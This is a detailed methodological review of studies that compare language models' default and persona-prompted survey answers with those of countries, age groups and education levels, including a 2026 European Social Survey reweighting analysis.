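Age gaps are no more consistent than education gaps. In the Pew polls, davinci scored 0.795 with Americans aged 18 to 29 and 0.770 with those over 65, a gap that the spread of older people's answers may explain. For the same groups, text-davinci-003 scored 0.700 and 0.698. Most of the InstructGPT raters were under 35, so if tuning had simply given the model its raters' outlook, it should have matched young people better. Among the online volunteers, GPT-4's correlation was 0.70 with people in their twenties and 0.60 with people in their sixties, but the older group gave fewer ratings than there were items.

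Liu, Maturi and colleagues (2024), in *The Generation Gap*, studied age in more depth. They put 249 questions from the seventh wave of the WVS to six models, including ChatGPT and the open models Mistral and Vicuna. Because small changes in wording altered the answers to more than half the questions, they used eight versions of each prompt and averaged the results. They divided the human respondents in each of 62 countries into six age groups, from 18–24 to 65 and over, which gave 372 groups.

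For each of 13 subjects, such as religion, security or ethics, they reduced the answers to three dimensions by principal components analysis and measured the distance between the model and every group. Within each country, they then ranked the age groups from 1 (closest to the model) to 6 (farthest) and fitted a straight line through the ranks. A slope of 1 means each age group is farther from the model than the next younger one, and a slope of −1 means the reverse.

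In the United States, the models' answers were closer to those of younger people on most subjects. Of the 78 slopes (six models on 13 subjects), 46 differed from zero in either direction at the 10% level, compared with about eight expected by chance. The ordering by age was especially regular for ethical questions, such as whether abortion is justifiable. For five of the six models, the p-value on these questions was 0.000, which is possible with six ranks only if they follow age perfectly. The models also tended to match younger respondents more closely in China, with exceptions such as questions about happiness. This tendency was less evident in Ethiopia and Nigeria.

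Ranks discard the size of the differences. Suppose a model's distances from the six age groups are 5.0, 5.1, 5.2, 5.3, 5.4 and 5.5. The slope is 1, as it would be for distances of 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, but in the first case age hardly matters and the model is far from every group. Liu, Maturi and colleagues defend their measure by noting that the age groups' own answers differed significantly in the countries they tested. But with more than a thousand respondents in a country, even a small difference can be statistically significant.

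They also made no adjustment for education. In many countries each generation has had more schooling than the last, so age is a proxy for schooling. Suppose a model scores 0.8 with graduates and 0.6 with everyone else, regardless of age, and that half of young people but only a fifth of old people have degrees. The young will then score 0.70 on average and the old 0.64. If the share of graduates falls with each older age group, the six age groups will rank in exact age order, from 1 to 6, even though age itself makes no difference. Researchers can use Wightman and colleagues' European data to separate the effects of age and education.

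The demographic explanation of Western skew includes both age and education, but the two would push models toward different countries. Ethiopia and Nigeria have younger populations than the United States, so if models matched young people because of their age, that would bring them closer to Ethiopians and Nigerians, whereas matching young people because of their schooling would have the opposite effect. A lean toward the young therefore cannot explain a skew toward rich, ageing countries unless it is really a lean toward educated people or internet users.

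The weak result in Ethiopia and Nigeria also counts against that reading. According to the ITU figures, the gap in internet use between young and old is widest in poor countries, so a model that resembled internet users should lean toward the young most clearly there. The result may be weak because both countries have few old people, which makes the opinions of the oldest groups harder to measure.

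### Whether models resemble any group

A ranking of groups by how closely a model's answers match theirs always puts some group first, even if the model is unlike all of them. Liu, Maturi and colleagues give an example in which ChatGPT's answer was far from those of every age group. They suspect that training on human preferences pushes models to extremes, such as the views of a very strict atheist. They claim only that the models lean toward young people's views, not that the models closely match them.

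Boelaert, Coavoux and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bias. How Do Generative Language Models Answer Opinion Polls?*, accept that models give biased answers but deny that the bias reflects the views of a particular social group. When they tested models as substitutes for survey respondents, a model's answers on each topic were strongly biased and varied little, but the direction of the bias changed at random from one topic to the next. They call this "machine bias". In a conference abstract, *Biais Humain, Biais Machine*, their coauthor Ollion had framed the issue as whether language models are WEIRD.

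If the group a model matches best changes from topic to topic, both explanations of Western skew are wrong to assume that it matches one group throughout. A model might answer like a Swedish graduate on divorce, like an elderly Texan on crime, and like no group on immigration. Its average over all topics would still be closer to some group than to others, even though the model had no special connection to that group.

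Other results support part of this argument. Santurkar and colleagues found that each of their 60 groups was closer to the overall American public than any model was. *Synthetic social data* (2025) found a similar pattern when comparing six models with the WVS. In most cases, even a small, skewed sample of people, or a sample from a single demographic group, came closer to the population's average than the models did. A model that simply stood in for one kind of person should match the population about as well as a sample of such people. Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *ChatGPT vs Social Surveys*, found that GPT's attitude scores were highly inconsistent and showed no clear ideological leaning.

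Checking which group is closest to a model on each topic tests whether the bias is random. Santurkar and colleagues calculated how often the group that matched a model best overall was also its best match on a single topic. The rate ranged from 0.39 to 0.62 across models and was 0.575 for text-davinci-003. Random picks would give about 0.25, given the number of groups they used for each trait. The models were therefore more consistent than chance, but far from fully consistent.

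For base models, this consistency may only reflect that near-random answers tend to fit the same groups every time, those whose members disagree with one another. This explanation is less convincing for text-davinci-003, which gave confident answers. Santurkar and colleagues also found that OpenAI's tuned models were particularly consistent in the level of education they matched best, which is hard to explain by a purely random bias. Although text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 leaned liberal overall, they were closest to conservatives on religion. Religion accounts for much of the separation between countries on the cultural map, so matching American liberals on other subjects may contribute less to Western skew than it seems to.

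The national results are also evidence against a purely random bias. Atari and colleagues found that a model's answers resemble a country's less as that country's cultural distance from the United States grows. If the model's errors pointed in a different direction on every topic, they would tend to cancel out over hundreds of questions, and this pattern would be weaker. Boelaert and colleagues studied models standing in for survey respondents, so their findings may not apply fully to the answers models give by default.

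A model can have a large error that applies to every group and a smaller lean toward some groups. In OpinionQA, text-davinci-003 was 0.284 from a perfect match with postgraduates and 0.316 from a perfect match with people who had not finished high school. About nine-tenths of the larger distance was therefore common to both groups, although part of that shared distance is the penalty for always giving one answer. On the WVS, DeepSeek-R1 was 0.10 from Americans and 0.21 from Egyptians, so only about half of the larger distance was shared. But the WVS figures compare two countries near the extremes of the world, while the OpinionQA figures compare levels of education within one country. DeepSeek-R1 also avoided most of the penalty because the researchers had asked it for percentages.

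## A European test that separates country from education, age and internet use

Comparisons of national averages ignore differences within countries, and most comparisons of subgroups have looked at one country at a time. In August 2026, Wightman and colleagues published a study of European data with individual answers from 30 countries and 15 facts about each respondent's background. This let them test whether models' answers are closer to Swedes' than to Bulgarians' because of nationality, or because Sweden has more of the kind of people whom models resemble. Richer and better educated Europeans matched the models more closely, but differences in population makeup explained very little of the gap between countries.

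### The survey and the models

The human answers came from the eleventh round of the European Social Survey (ESS), conducted in 2023 and 2024. Every two years, the ESS surveys random samples of people aged 15 and over in private households, whatever their nationality or language. Wightman and colleagues used data from 30 countries, including Israel and Ukraine. According to the ESS, interviews in these countries were face to face and lasted about an hour. The sample has 50,116 people, ranging from 685 in Cyprus to 2,865 in Italy.

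Wightman and colleagues chose 47 questions about values. Of these, 21 are Schwartz's short descriptions of people, and the rest cover subjects such as trust, income inequality, homosexuality, the European Union, climate change and gender equality. They put the questions to ten commercial models: GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V3 and V4, Mistral Large, and Mistral Medium 3.5 at two settings. They asked each question 20 times in English and took the most common answer.

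If a model refused to answer a question all 20 times, the researchers dropped that question for every model, which left 45 questions. The dropped questions included one on where respondents place themselves between left and right, and one on how often women exaggerate claims of sexual harassment. Both are politically divisive, so dropping them may have hidden some differences between groups.

### Scoring one respondent

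Each respondent gets an alignment score with each model. On a single question, it is

1 − |respondent's answer − model's answer| / (highest option − lowest option)

and the respondent's overall score is the average over all the questions. An invented respondent who answered only four questions might look like this:

| Question | Scale | Respondent | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most people can be trusted | 0 to 10 | 4 | 6 | 0.80 |
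| Gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish | 1 to 5 | 2 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Obedience is among the most important values for children to learn | 1 to 5 | 2 | 4 | 0.50 |
| Tradition matters to this person | 1 to 6 | 2 | 3 | 0.80 |

The average score is 0.71. If two people's scores differ by 0.01, one person's answers are closer to the model's by an average of 0.1 points on a scale from 0 to 10, or 0.04 points on a scale from 1 to 5. The variation between people is also small, though, because each score is an average over 45 questions. The paper's margins of error imply that individual scores have a standard deviation of only about 0.06.

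Scoring a model against individuals rather than national averages can give a country a low score because its people disagree with each other, even if the model's answer lies exactly in the middle of their views. If a model answers 3 on a scale from 1 to 5 and everyone in a country also answers 3, the country scores 1. If half its people answer 2 and half answer 4, the national average is still 3 but the score is 0.75.

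The models' average scores ranged from 0.581 for GPT-5.5 to 0.745 for Opus 4.7. Because the same groups tended to score higher on most models, Wightman and colleagues mainly report deviations, meaning a group's average score minus the whole population's, averaged over the ten models. Deviations were also more reliable than the scores. When the researchers resampled each model's 20 answers, the most common answer changed at least once on 23 of the 45 questions for DeepSeek V4, but on only 4 for Opus 4.6. DeepSeek V4's average score could have been anywhere from 0.594 to 0.650, depending on which answers they drew and which questions they kept, while the differences between groups hardly changed.

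### Education, income and occupation

The socio-economic results fit the demographic explanation. People with more education were closer to the models, with a noticeable jump between a master's degree and a doctorate. People with higher incomes, people who had grown up without money troubles and white-collar workers were also closer, while the unemployed tended to score low. The largest of these gaps, 0.0385, was between the people who felt best about their household's income and those who felt worst.

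These figures cover Europe as a whole, one trait at a time. People who feel comfortable about money are more common in rich countries, so part of the 0.0385 may be a difference between countries. Educated people also tend to earn more, so one cannot add up the gaps for education, income and occupation.

### City dwellers, young people and internet users

The results for the other traits did not fit the demographic explanation. Of the five residential groups, models were closest to people who lived on a farm or in a home in the countryside, who scored 0.0145 above the European average. Models should be closest to city dwellers if urban people write most of the text. People in the suburbs also scored higher than people in big cities, and there was no steady trend from urban to rural. Respondents chose the description of their own area, so a commuter with a house outside Stockholm could have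 counted as living in the countryside. Some countries also have many more countryside homes than others, which could affect a figure for the whole continent.

On average, the models matched the youngest and oldest generations worse than those in between, but some models were closer to younger people and others to older people. There is no sign here of the general lean toward the young that Liu, Maturi and colleagues found for earlier models in the United States.

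The heaviest and lightest internet users both scored above average, an equally odd pattern. Wightman and colleagues suggest that heavy users may have written more of the training text, and leave the result for light users to be explored. They describe light users as spending "little to no time online". But under the European Social Survey's *ESS Round 11 Source Questionnaire* (2022), interviewers ask about time online only if the respondent uses the internet every day or most days. The lightest users in the data are therefore people who go online regularly but briefly, such as someone who checks email every morning. The data leave out people who go online a few times a week or less, including those who never do.

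This probably explains why 22.5% of respondents have no figure for internet time. The results for this trait don't compare people who are online with people who are not, which is the comparison that matters most to the demographic explanation. They compare only regular users, among whom the link between internet time and closeness to the models is not simple.

### Religion and the gap between countries

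Religion separated people more than any socio-economic trait. Less religious people were closer to the models, and Muslims were the farthest of any group, at 0.035 below the average. Wightman and colleagues think questions about homosexuality and gender may account for much of this, because most models either refuse such questions or answer in favour of equal rights. People interested in politics also matched the models better than people who were not.

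| Trait | Closer to the models | Farther from the models | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | Sweden | Bulgaria | 0.0896 |
| Religious denomination | Protestants | Muslims and Eastern Orthodox Christians | 0.051 |
| Feeling about household income | most comfortable | least comfortable | 0.0385 |
| Gender | women | men | 0.0095 |
| Immigration background | Western | non-Western | 0.0068 |

The countries at the top were mostly in Scandinavia and central Europe, and those at the bottom included some Balkan and Baltic countries, so something like Western skew appears within Europe. The gap between Sweden and Bulgaria is almost twice the widest demographic gap and about one and a half times the standard deviation of individual scores.

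However, that comparison exaggerates the effect of nationality relative to the traits. Sweden and Bulgaria are the extremes of 30 countries, whereas most of the traits have only a handful of categories, and the gap between extremes grows with the number of categories. For the average model, the standard deviation of the 30 national averages was 0.025. If those averages follow a bell curve, two countries picked at random would typically differ by about 0.028, which is less than the gap between people who feel well off and people who feel poor.

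Religion is also hard to separate from nationality here. Most of Europe's Orthodox Christians live in a few eastern and south-eastern countries and most of its Protestants live in the north, so the 0.051 may largely reflect where people live. The distance between Sweden and Bulgaria may also partly reflect their religions.

### Giving every country the same mix of people

To find out how much of the spread between countries was a composition effect, Wightman and colleagues used inverse propensity weighting. This is a form of reweighting for cases with too many traits to adjust group by group. A respondent's propensity score is the probability that someone with the same traits lives in that respondent's country. The weight is

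survey weight / propensity score

where the survey weight corrects for ordinary flaws in the sample. People who are unusual for their country get a low propensity score and so count for more.

An example with one trait, education, shows how the weighting works. Suppose a survey has 1,000 people from country A, 500 of them educated, and 1,000 from country B, 100 of them educated. One in six of the survey's 600 educated people lives in B, so each educated person in B gets a weight of 6. Of the other 1,400 people, 900 live in B, so each of those 900 gets a weight of about 1.56. B's educated people now count as 600 and its other people as 1,400. This makes B's weighted sample 30% educated, the same as the two countries' combined sample, and the same procedure brings A to 30% as well.

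With 15 traits, most combinations are too rare to estimate probabilities by counting people. The researchers therefore trained boosted decision trees, a machine-learning method, to estimate each person's probability of living in each country. Each person's estimate came from a model trained on the four-fifths of the sample that excluded them. The country with the highest estimated probability was correct 35% of the time, compared with roughly 3% for random guessing. The populations therefore differ considerably in these traits, so reweighting could have substantially reduced the national gaps if composition caused them.

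It removed little. The table shows the standard deviation of the 30 national averages for each model:

| Model | Before reweighting | After reweighting | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0315 | 0.0294 | 7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.0205 | 0.0188 | 8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0261 | 0.0244 | 7% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.0234 | 0.0228 | 3% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 0.0231 | 0.0228 | 1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.0247 | 0.0240 | 3% |
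| GPT-5.5 | 0.0249 | 0.0241 | 3% |
| Mistral Large | 0.0168 | 0.0143 | 15% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 (high) | 0.0295 | 0.0284 | 4% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 (medium) | 0.0296 | 0.0285 | 4% |

The fall is statistically distinguishable from zero only for the three Claude models and Mistral Large. If the purely demographic explanation were right and the 15 traits captured it, the figures in the second column would be close to zero.

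Older data on schooling show why the fall is so small. In the 2012 round of the ESS, 42% of Swedish respondents and 23% of Bulgarian ones had a degree or an advanced vocational qualification, according to GESIS, a German social science institute. For that difference of 19 percentage points alone to produce a gap of 0.0896, these highly educated people would have to score about 0.47 higher than everyone else. The largest difference between any two groups in the study is less than an eighth of that. Estonia (43%) and Lithuania (40%) also had about the same share of highly educated people as Sweden, yet some Baltic countries were among those the models matched worst.

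### Checks on the reweighting

A few respondents with very low propensity scores can dominate a reweighted average. Someone with a score of 0.001 would count a thousand times, even before survey weights are applied. Wightman and colleagues therefore raised every score below 0.01 to 0.01, which affected 2,317 people, or 4.6% of the sample. They also tried dropping those people, and then everyone with a score below 0.05, about a quarter of the sample. The choice of method affected the results for some countries. Israel started about 0.02 below the European average, and reweighting moved it close to the average when low scores were raised but left it near its starting point when people were dropped. The broad order of the countries and the spread between them stayed much the same.

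The researchers also checked how similar the reweighted samples were, using the standardised mean difference, which is the gap between a country's sample and the target mix in units of standard deviation. The average over all traits was below 0.15 in every country. A common rule of thumb is 0.1, so the match was reasonable but incomplete, and it was worst for religious denomination. Weighting cannot easily give Bulgaria the same share of Protestants as the rest of Europe if its sample contains hardly any. Some of the remaining spread between countries could therefore come from religion.

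Religion is an awkward trait to adjust for because many people would call Orthodoxy part of Bulgarian culture, while the demographic explanation is about education, age and internet use. Adjusting for religion should normally make countries look more alike, so it is notable that the gaps remained after even a partial adjustment. But because the researchers weighted on all 15 traits at once, their result does not show what adjusting for education, age and internet use alone would do. An adjustment for religion could in principle hide an effect of education that ran in the opposite direction.

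### How much country and background each explain

The reweighting concerned national averages. Wightman and colleagues also tried to predict individuals' scores, first from country alone, then from the 15 traits, then from both. They measured success by R², the share of the variation between people that the predictions account for. To avoid counting chance fits as success, they always made the predictions for a tenth of the sample that they had set aside.

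| Information used | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|
| Country alone | 7.3% (Mistral Large) to 27.8% (Claude Opus 4.6); 15% to 22% for the other models |
| Country and all 15 traits | 27.8% (DeepSeek V4) to 42.8% (Claude Opus 4.7) |

The study reports that, for every model, country alone explained about as much as all 15 traits together, or more. In some studies of human values, country explains only a few per cent of the variation in individuals' answers, which is much less. One reason for the difference is that averaging over 45 questions cancels much of the noise in a person's individual answers, so country and background can each explain a larger share of the variation that remains.

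Neither figure isolates the effect it seems to measure. The traits predict where people live, so a prediction from traits alone includes some of the effect of country. A better guide to differences among people in the same country is how much the traits add once country is known. For DeepSeek V4, they add between 6 and 13 percentage points, less than country explains. For Opus 4.7, they add between 21 and 28 points, about as much as country explains or more.

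The results for Mistral Large are hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that country alone does at least as well as the traits for all models. If country explains 7.3% and country and the traits together explain at least 27.8%, then the traits add at least 20 points. Interactions may be part of the reason, since Mistral Large was the only model for which letting the effect of one trait depend on the others helped a lot. The balance between country and traits differs more from model to model than "on par" suggests.

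Education and other background traits can have a large effect within countries even though reweighting fails to close the gaps between countries, as long as the countries do not differ much in those traits.

For the other models, interactions improved the predictions only slightly. Wightman and colleagues infer that traits such as education have much the same effect across Europe. If so, the dispute about whether a degree has the same effect on values everywhere matters less within Europe than it might elsewhere, and reweighting to a different mix of people would probably have given a similar result, because the gap between Swedes and Bulgarians would be about as large among graduates as among everyone else. But a single country makes up only a few per cent of the sample, so education could have the opposite effect in one or two countries without changing the overall R² very much.

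### Broad values and opinions on current issues

The result depends on the choice of questions, as in the debate about human values. When the researchers used only Schwartz's 21 descriptions, country explained a much smaller share of the variation for the GPT and DeepSeek models and Mistral Medium 3.5, and much less than the traits did. Opus 4.6 was the only model for which country still explained far more than the traits.

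Wightman and colleagues suggest that the broader questions may reflect a country's political climate and media. Most studies of Western skew use surveys that include such questions, so the full set is the closer comparison. The Schwartz result is a reason not to treat the country effect as fixed.

### Middling answers and habits of answering

Response styles, such as a habit of choosing the ends of a scale or staying near the middle, affect alignment scores directly. If a model always picks the middle option, a respondent who answers 2 or 4 on every five-point question will score 0.75 with it, and one who answers 1 or 5 will score 0.5, whichever side they take. That gap of 0.25 is much larger than any in the study, and it reflects no shared values. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found a similar problem in older models, whose near-random answers fitted whichever group was most evenly divided.

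Wightman and colleagues ran two checks. First, they measured how extreme each respondent's answers were, as the average distance from the middle of the scale, and compared this with the respondent's scores. People who gave extreme answers had clearly lower scores with Opus 4.6 and Mistral Large, as one would expect if those two models often gave middling answers. (Elsewhere the paper names Opus 4.7, not 4.6, as the Claude model that tended to choose the midpoint.) Second, they scored every group against an imaginary model that always answers in the middle. Groups differed in how well they matched this model, but these differences did not reproduce the main results.

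The checks are reassuring for most models but less so for Opus 4.6, which had the largest country effect and a clear link between scores and extreme answers. If Bulgarians use the ends of the scale more than Swedes do, response style could explain some of the model's distance from Bulgaria. But Mistral Large had the same link and the smallest country effect, so response style doesn't necessarily create large gaps between countries.

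Another response habit is agreeing with everything. The alignment formula uses the raw answers, without the correction Schwartz recommends for this habit. If two people have identical priorities but one rates every description a step higher on the six-point scale, their scores on those questions could differ by up to 0.2. Checking for extreme answers catches only part of this, because someone who calls every description "somewhat like me" leans toward agreement without choosing extreme answers.

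The same goes for translation. Wightman and colleagues cite Davidov, Schmidt and Schwartz (2008), in *Bringing Values Back In*, as evidence that the ESS measures values consistently enough across countries. But that study found that researchers could compare the average importance of values only within certain subsets of its 20 countries. This limit matters because a score that measures distance from a model depends on the level of people's answers. The study also didn't cover the Baltic countries, Bulgaria, Serbia, Croatia or Montenegro, so the evidence is thinnest for the part of Europe that the models matched worst.

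### Questions in English

The respondents answered in their own languages and the models in English. When Liu and colleagues prompted models in the language of the people they were being compared with, the models' answers moved closer to those people's in more than 82% of 240 cases. If Wightman and colleagues had asked in Bulgarian, the models might have come closer to Bulgarians. Part of their country effect may therefore come from using English. English cannot be the whole explanation, since Sweden came first, ahead of Ireland and the United Kingdom.

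They also used only one wording of the prompt, so that the models would get the same questions as people did. They note that earlier work had found similar models fairly consistent on such questions. But Geng, He and Trotta (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Chameleons?*, ran millions of simulated ESS interviews and found that the choice of prompt had a fundamental effect on both the bias and the variability of the answers. Their models were older and were playing the part of respondents, so the finding may not fully apply here.

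### Average Europeans and the authors of text

Wightman and colleagues gave every country the mix of people found in the ESS as a whole. Each country contributed to that mix in proportion to its sample size, so Bulgaria, with 2,239 respondents, counted almost as much as Germany, with 2,420. This mix is as good as most others for measuring a composition effect, but it represents the average respondent, while the demographic explanation is about the people who write the text that models learn from.

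If Bulgarians who write online thought much like Swedes who do, but other Bulgarians did not, the two countries would still be far apart after reweighting, because people who write online would be a small part of both samples. The weak interactions are slight evidence against such a split among Bulgarians, but a small group could differ from the general pattern without changing the interactions much.

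The European Social Survey asks whether respondents posted or shared anything about politics online in the past year. This question is not among the 15 traits, but it would come closer to identifying people who write online. Comparing Bulgarians and Swedes who said yes would test the demographic explanation more directly than comparing people by the hours they spend online, though this group would still include many who only share what others have written.

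### The lack of a test outside Europe

Nearly all of the 30 countries are rich, well educated and online by world standards, so they differ less in education and internet use than the United States and Ethiopia do. Composition could therefore explain more of the skew worldwide, especially if graduates and non-graduates differ more in outlook in poorer countries. But national cultures also differ more worldwide than within Europe, so the share that composition explains might not rise at all. The European data cannot show which effect would be larger.

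Wightman and colleagues call for similar work with the Afrobarometer and the Latinobarómetro, the main opinion surveys of Africa and Latin America. No comparable study of models' default answers seems to have used either survey or the WVS yet.

*DVMap* (Zhu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) comes close to such a test. It analysed human answers from the seventh wave of the WVS and found that religion, income or occupation predicted some values considerably better than country did. This suggests that background may matter more in a worldwide sample than the European results imply, at least on certain subjects. But a trait can predict people's values without predicting how close those values are to a model's. When *DVMap* tested models, it told them whom to imitate, so it did not measure their default answers.

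*Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models* also relied on imitation, but compared people with the same background on different continents. The model's answers were very close to the human ones on 69.4% of the questions for urban graduates in North America, 66.7% for those in Asia and 52.8% for those in Europe. How well the model could imitate graduates evidently depended on their continent, but the differences did not favour the West as a whole.

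The data for a proper test already exist. *SimBench* (2025), a collection of tests of how well models simulate groups of people, includes 213 questions from the Afrobarometer's 2023 data. Those data cover 39 countries, with 1,200 to 2,400 people in each, and include each respondent's country, age, education and type of area. *Multidimensional Political Attitudes and Polarization Across 141 Countries* (2026) merged surveys from around the world. Its data include age, sex and education for 95% to 96% of respondents, whether they live in an urban or rural area for 77%, and internet use for only 34%. Researchers could therefore adjust for education and age for almost all respondents, but would have to test the role of internet use on a much smaller sample.

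## What changes when a model is told a respondent's country, age and education

Nobody seems to have compared models' default answers with those of subgroups across the world, so most evidence about subgroups outside Europe comes from persona prompts. These instruct a model to answer as a certain kind of person, such as a 70-year-old Slovak woman who left school early. They test imitation, so they do not show whom a model resembles by default.

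Persona prompts vary widely in detail. *Cultural Divergence Preservation* (2026) gives an example that names only a country and asks the model to answer as "an average human being" born and living there. Other prompts list eight or more traits copied from a real respondent's survey record.

If a model's answers hardly change when the prompt changes from "graduate" to "non-graduate", the model may still be right, because the two groups may hardly differ. A fair measure is

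responsiveness = change in the model's average answer / difference between the two groups' average answers

A value of 1 means the model reproduces the difference correctly, 0 means the label does not change its answers, and anything above 1 means it exaggerates the difference. Researchers usually report only how far the model's answers moved or how closely they ended up matching people's answers.

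### Matched people in Egypt and the United States

*Investigating Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2024), by Badr AlKhamissi and colleagues, used a design similar to the comparison of the Cairo and Chicago graduates. The seventh wave of the WVS had 1,200 respondents in Egypt and 2,596 in the United States. The researchers described each respondent by region and five other traits, and kept only Egyptians who had an American counterpart matching on those five. This left 303 distinct personas in each country.

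The two sets of personas had the same mix of traits, so that mix could not explain why a model imitated one country better than the other. But matching discards people with no counterpart in the other country, which would include many Egyptian early school leavers if few people in the United States leave school early.

The researchers prompted the models in both Arabic and English. *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues, 2026) reports that the researchers found the match between model and human answers varied with people's traits and across culturally sensitive topics. The models they tested are now several generations old.

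### Country, age and education in China, Slovakia and the United States

*Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* made a persona from each combination of country, sex, age and education that had at least ten survey respondents. This gave 23 Chinese, 23 Slovak and 17 American personas. The researchers used Slovakia in place of Poland, which was not in that wave of the survey. They asked three small models how important God was in the persona's life, on a scale from 1 to 10, and repeated the question 100 times for each persona. The models were Google's Gemma3-12B, the Polish Bielik-11B and the Chinese Qwen3-4B.

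The error in the table is the Wasserstein distance between the model's answers and people's, divided by its maximum of 9, so 0 is a perfect match.

| | China | Slovakia | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's average answer (1 to 10) | 2.8 | 6.4 | 6.7 |
| Bielik-11B's error | 0.173 | 0.249 | 0.288 |
| Gemma3-12B's error | 0.199 | 0.306 | 0.293 |
| Qwen3-4B's error | 0.436 | 0.286 | 0.348 |

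Errors clearly depended on country, though not in the same way for every model. The paper's test statistics imply that country accounts for about 39% of the variation in error among personas given to the same model. The other 61% is variation among personas from the same country, which includes sampling noise and any effects of sex, age and education. The researchers did not separate these.

Among the groups each model matched worst, errors show little relation to education. Qwen's five worst-matched groups were all Chinese men. Among those over 65, the error was 0.583 for lower education, 0.637 for medium and 0.611 for higher, so it did not fall steadily as education rose. Bielik's five worst-matched groups were all American, with medium or higher education. If models imitate people badly because those people write little, groups with lower education should have been near the top of both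 models' lists of worst-matched groups.

The researchers' method of choosing the worst groups made small ones hard to detect. They ranked groups by the lower end of a 95% confidence interval, which was about 0.30 wide for the smallest groups and less than 0.05 for the largest. The survey also included few Americans with little schooling. Taday Morocho and colleagues could use only 45 of them from the same data, or fewer than six per combination of sex and age band, so most of those combinations probably fell below the minimum of ten respondents. The study therefore includes almost no Americans who left school early, the group on which the national and demographic explanations differ.

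The country label had a large effect on some models. Bielik mostly answered 1 or 2 when given a Chinese persona and between 5 and 8 when given a Slovak or American one. Qwen mostly answered 7 or 8 whatever the persona, so it missed most of the 3.6-point difference between Slovaks and Chinese people.

The researchers describe Gemma as answering 7 for nearly every persona in all three countries, but this does not fit their figures for China. The distance between two sets of answers is at least the difference between their averages. Chinese respondents averaged 2.8, so a constant 7 would give an error of at least (7 − 2.8)/9, or 0.47, but the reported error is 0.199. If that figure is correct, Gemma's answers as a Chinese person averaged at most about 4.6, and the country label changed them considerably.

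The choice of question also favoured a large country effect. The researchers picked the question about the importance of God because its answers varied more between countries than answers to the other questions they considered. Education might matter more, relative to country, on a subject such as trust in other people.

The researchers then trained Bielik further on answers to questions unrelated to religion, taken from the five American groups it had matched worst. Its error on the question about God fell by 16.8% for those groups. Of the other American groups, six improved and six got worse. Bielik's answers to the question generally rose, so its average error fell by 10.4% for Slovaks, who are fairly religious, and rose by 50.2% for Chinese people, who are not. If it had learned something about, say, young men with medium education, it should have improved for such men in every country.

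### Country, age and gender in everyday dilemmas

Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026), in *Whose Norms?*, tested the effects of country and age on a different kind of question. They asked six models to choose between a local custom and a person's conflicting preference in everyday situations. At an Indian dinner, for example, custom may require a guest to wait for the host, but the guest would rather start while the food is hot. The researchers varied the countries of the two people in the scene, their gender, and whether they were younger or older.

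Country shifted the models' choices by 7.8%, compared with 1% for age and 0.7% for gender. The models were more likely to set custom aside in Western, English-speaking and Latin American settings than in most Asian and Middle Eastern ones.

These figures overstate the advantage of country over age. The situations came from well over a hundred countries, while age had only two values, which favours country, as in the European data. Changing the country where a scene takes place also changes the custom. One scene is about covering one's hair in Afghanistan and another is about tipping in an American restaurant, and a model could treat these differently without having any view of Afghans or Americans. The prompts did not mention education.

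A model whose answers change little with a respondent's age may still be imitating people accurately. Borah and colleagues asked 200 people in Brazil, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States about some of the situations. The country where the scene was set best predicted whether they followed the custom. The effects of age and gender were small and not statistically significant, so a model that ignored age would be nearly right on these questions.

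The labels in the main experiment described characters in a story. In a separate persona test, the researchers told the models to answer as a person with a participant's country, age and gender. They measured error as how far the models' rate of choosing the preference was from people's, with 0 being a perfect match. The persona reduced the error from 0.278 to 0.217 for OLMo and from 0.188 to 0.146 for Qwen. It raised DeepSeek's error, which had started lower, from 0.092 to 0.128. The other three models changed little or got slightly worse.

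### Whether extra traits improve the match

If labels such as education and occupation gave a model useful information, adding more of them should bring its answers closer to people's own. Taday Morocho and colleagues tested this with American respondents to the WVS. They put 31 questions to Llama-2-13B and Qwen3-4B, once with no persona and once with up to eight of a respondent's traits: gender, age, education, employment, occupation, income, religion and ethnicity. They then compared each answer with the respondent's own.

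The persona made almost no difference overall. Qwen matched the respondent's answer exactly 39.1% of the time without it and 39.8% with it, while Llama's rate fell from 37.0% to 36.6%. Random guessing would have been right 27.3% of the time. Most of the larger changes were on a few questions and in small groups of respondents.

The results by education are more interesting than the overall figures. The scores below give partial credit for near misses on ordered scales:

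| Education | Qwen, no persona | Qwen, persona | Llama, no persona | Llama, persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower (45 people) | 0.584 | 0.601 | 0.590 | 0.610 |
| Middle (about 1,130) | 0.615 | 0.619 | 0.611 | 0.605 |
| Higher (about 1,150) | 0.642 | 0.637 | 0.632 | 0.618 |

Without a persona, both models matched better-educated Americans more closely, as some earlier models did in their default answers. A random guesser scored between 0.534 and 0.540 against each of the three groups, so differences in how widely each group's answers were spread do not explain the pattern. But the gap is small, and the researchers did not adjust it for age, income or politics.

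The persona narrowed the gap in match between respondents with higher and lower education, from 0.058 to 0.036 for Qwen and from 0.042 to 0.008 for Llama. Part of the narrowing came from a worse match with the best educated. The prompt added all the traits at once, so the narrowing can't be attributed to the education label in particular.

Age made hardly any difference to the default scores. With the persona, Llama's score fell from 0.621 to 0.602 for people in their fifties but was almost unchanged for people in their twenties. Giving the model more details about the older respondents evidently did not help it answer like them.

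*Demographic Prompting at Scale* (Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim, 2026) separated the traits by testing every combination. The researchers asked five models, with 3 to 12 billion parameters each, to predict how a described person would rate English texts for qualities such as toxicity and politeness, or which emotion the person would attribute to a text. For most tasks they measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement.

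One study found that giving a model one to three well-chosen traits usually worked best, if traits helped at all, and that giving it the full set never did. On toxicity, Mistral's kappa rose from 0.276 to 0.323 when the prompt gave a person's LGBTQ status and politics. On politeness, four of the five models did best with no traits. Adding race alone reduced Llama's kappa from 0.349 to 0.252.

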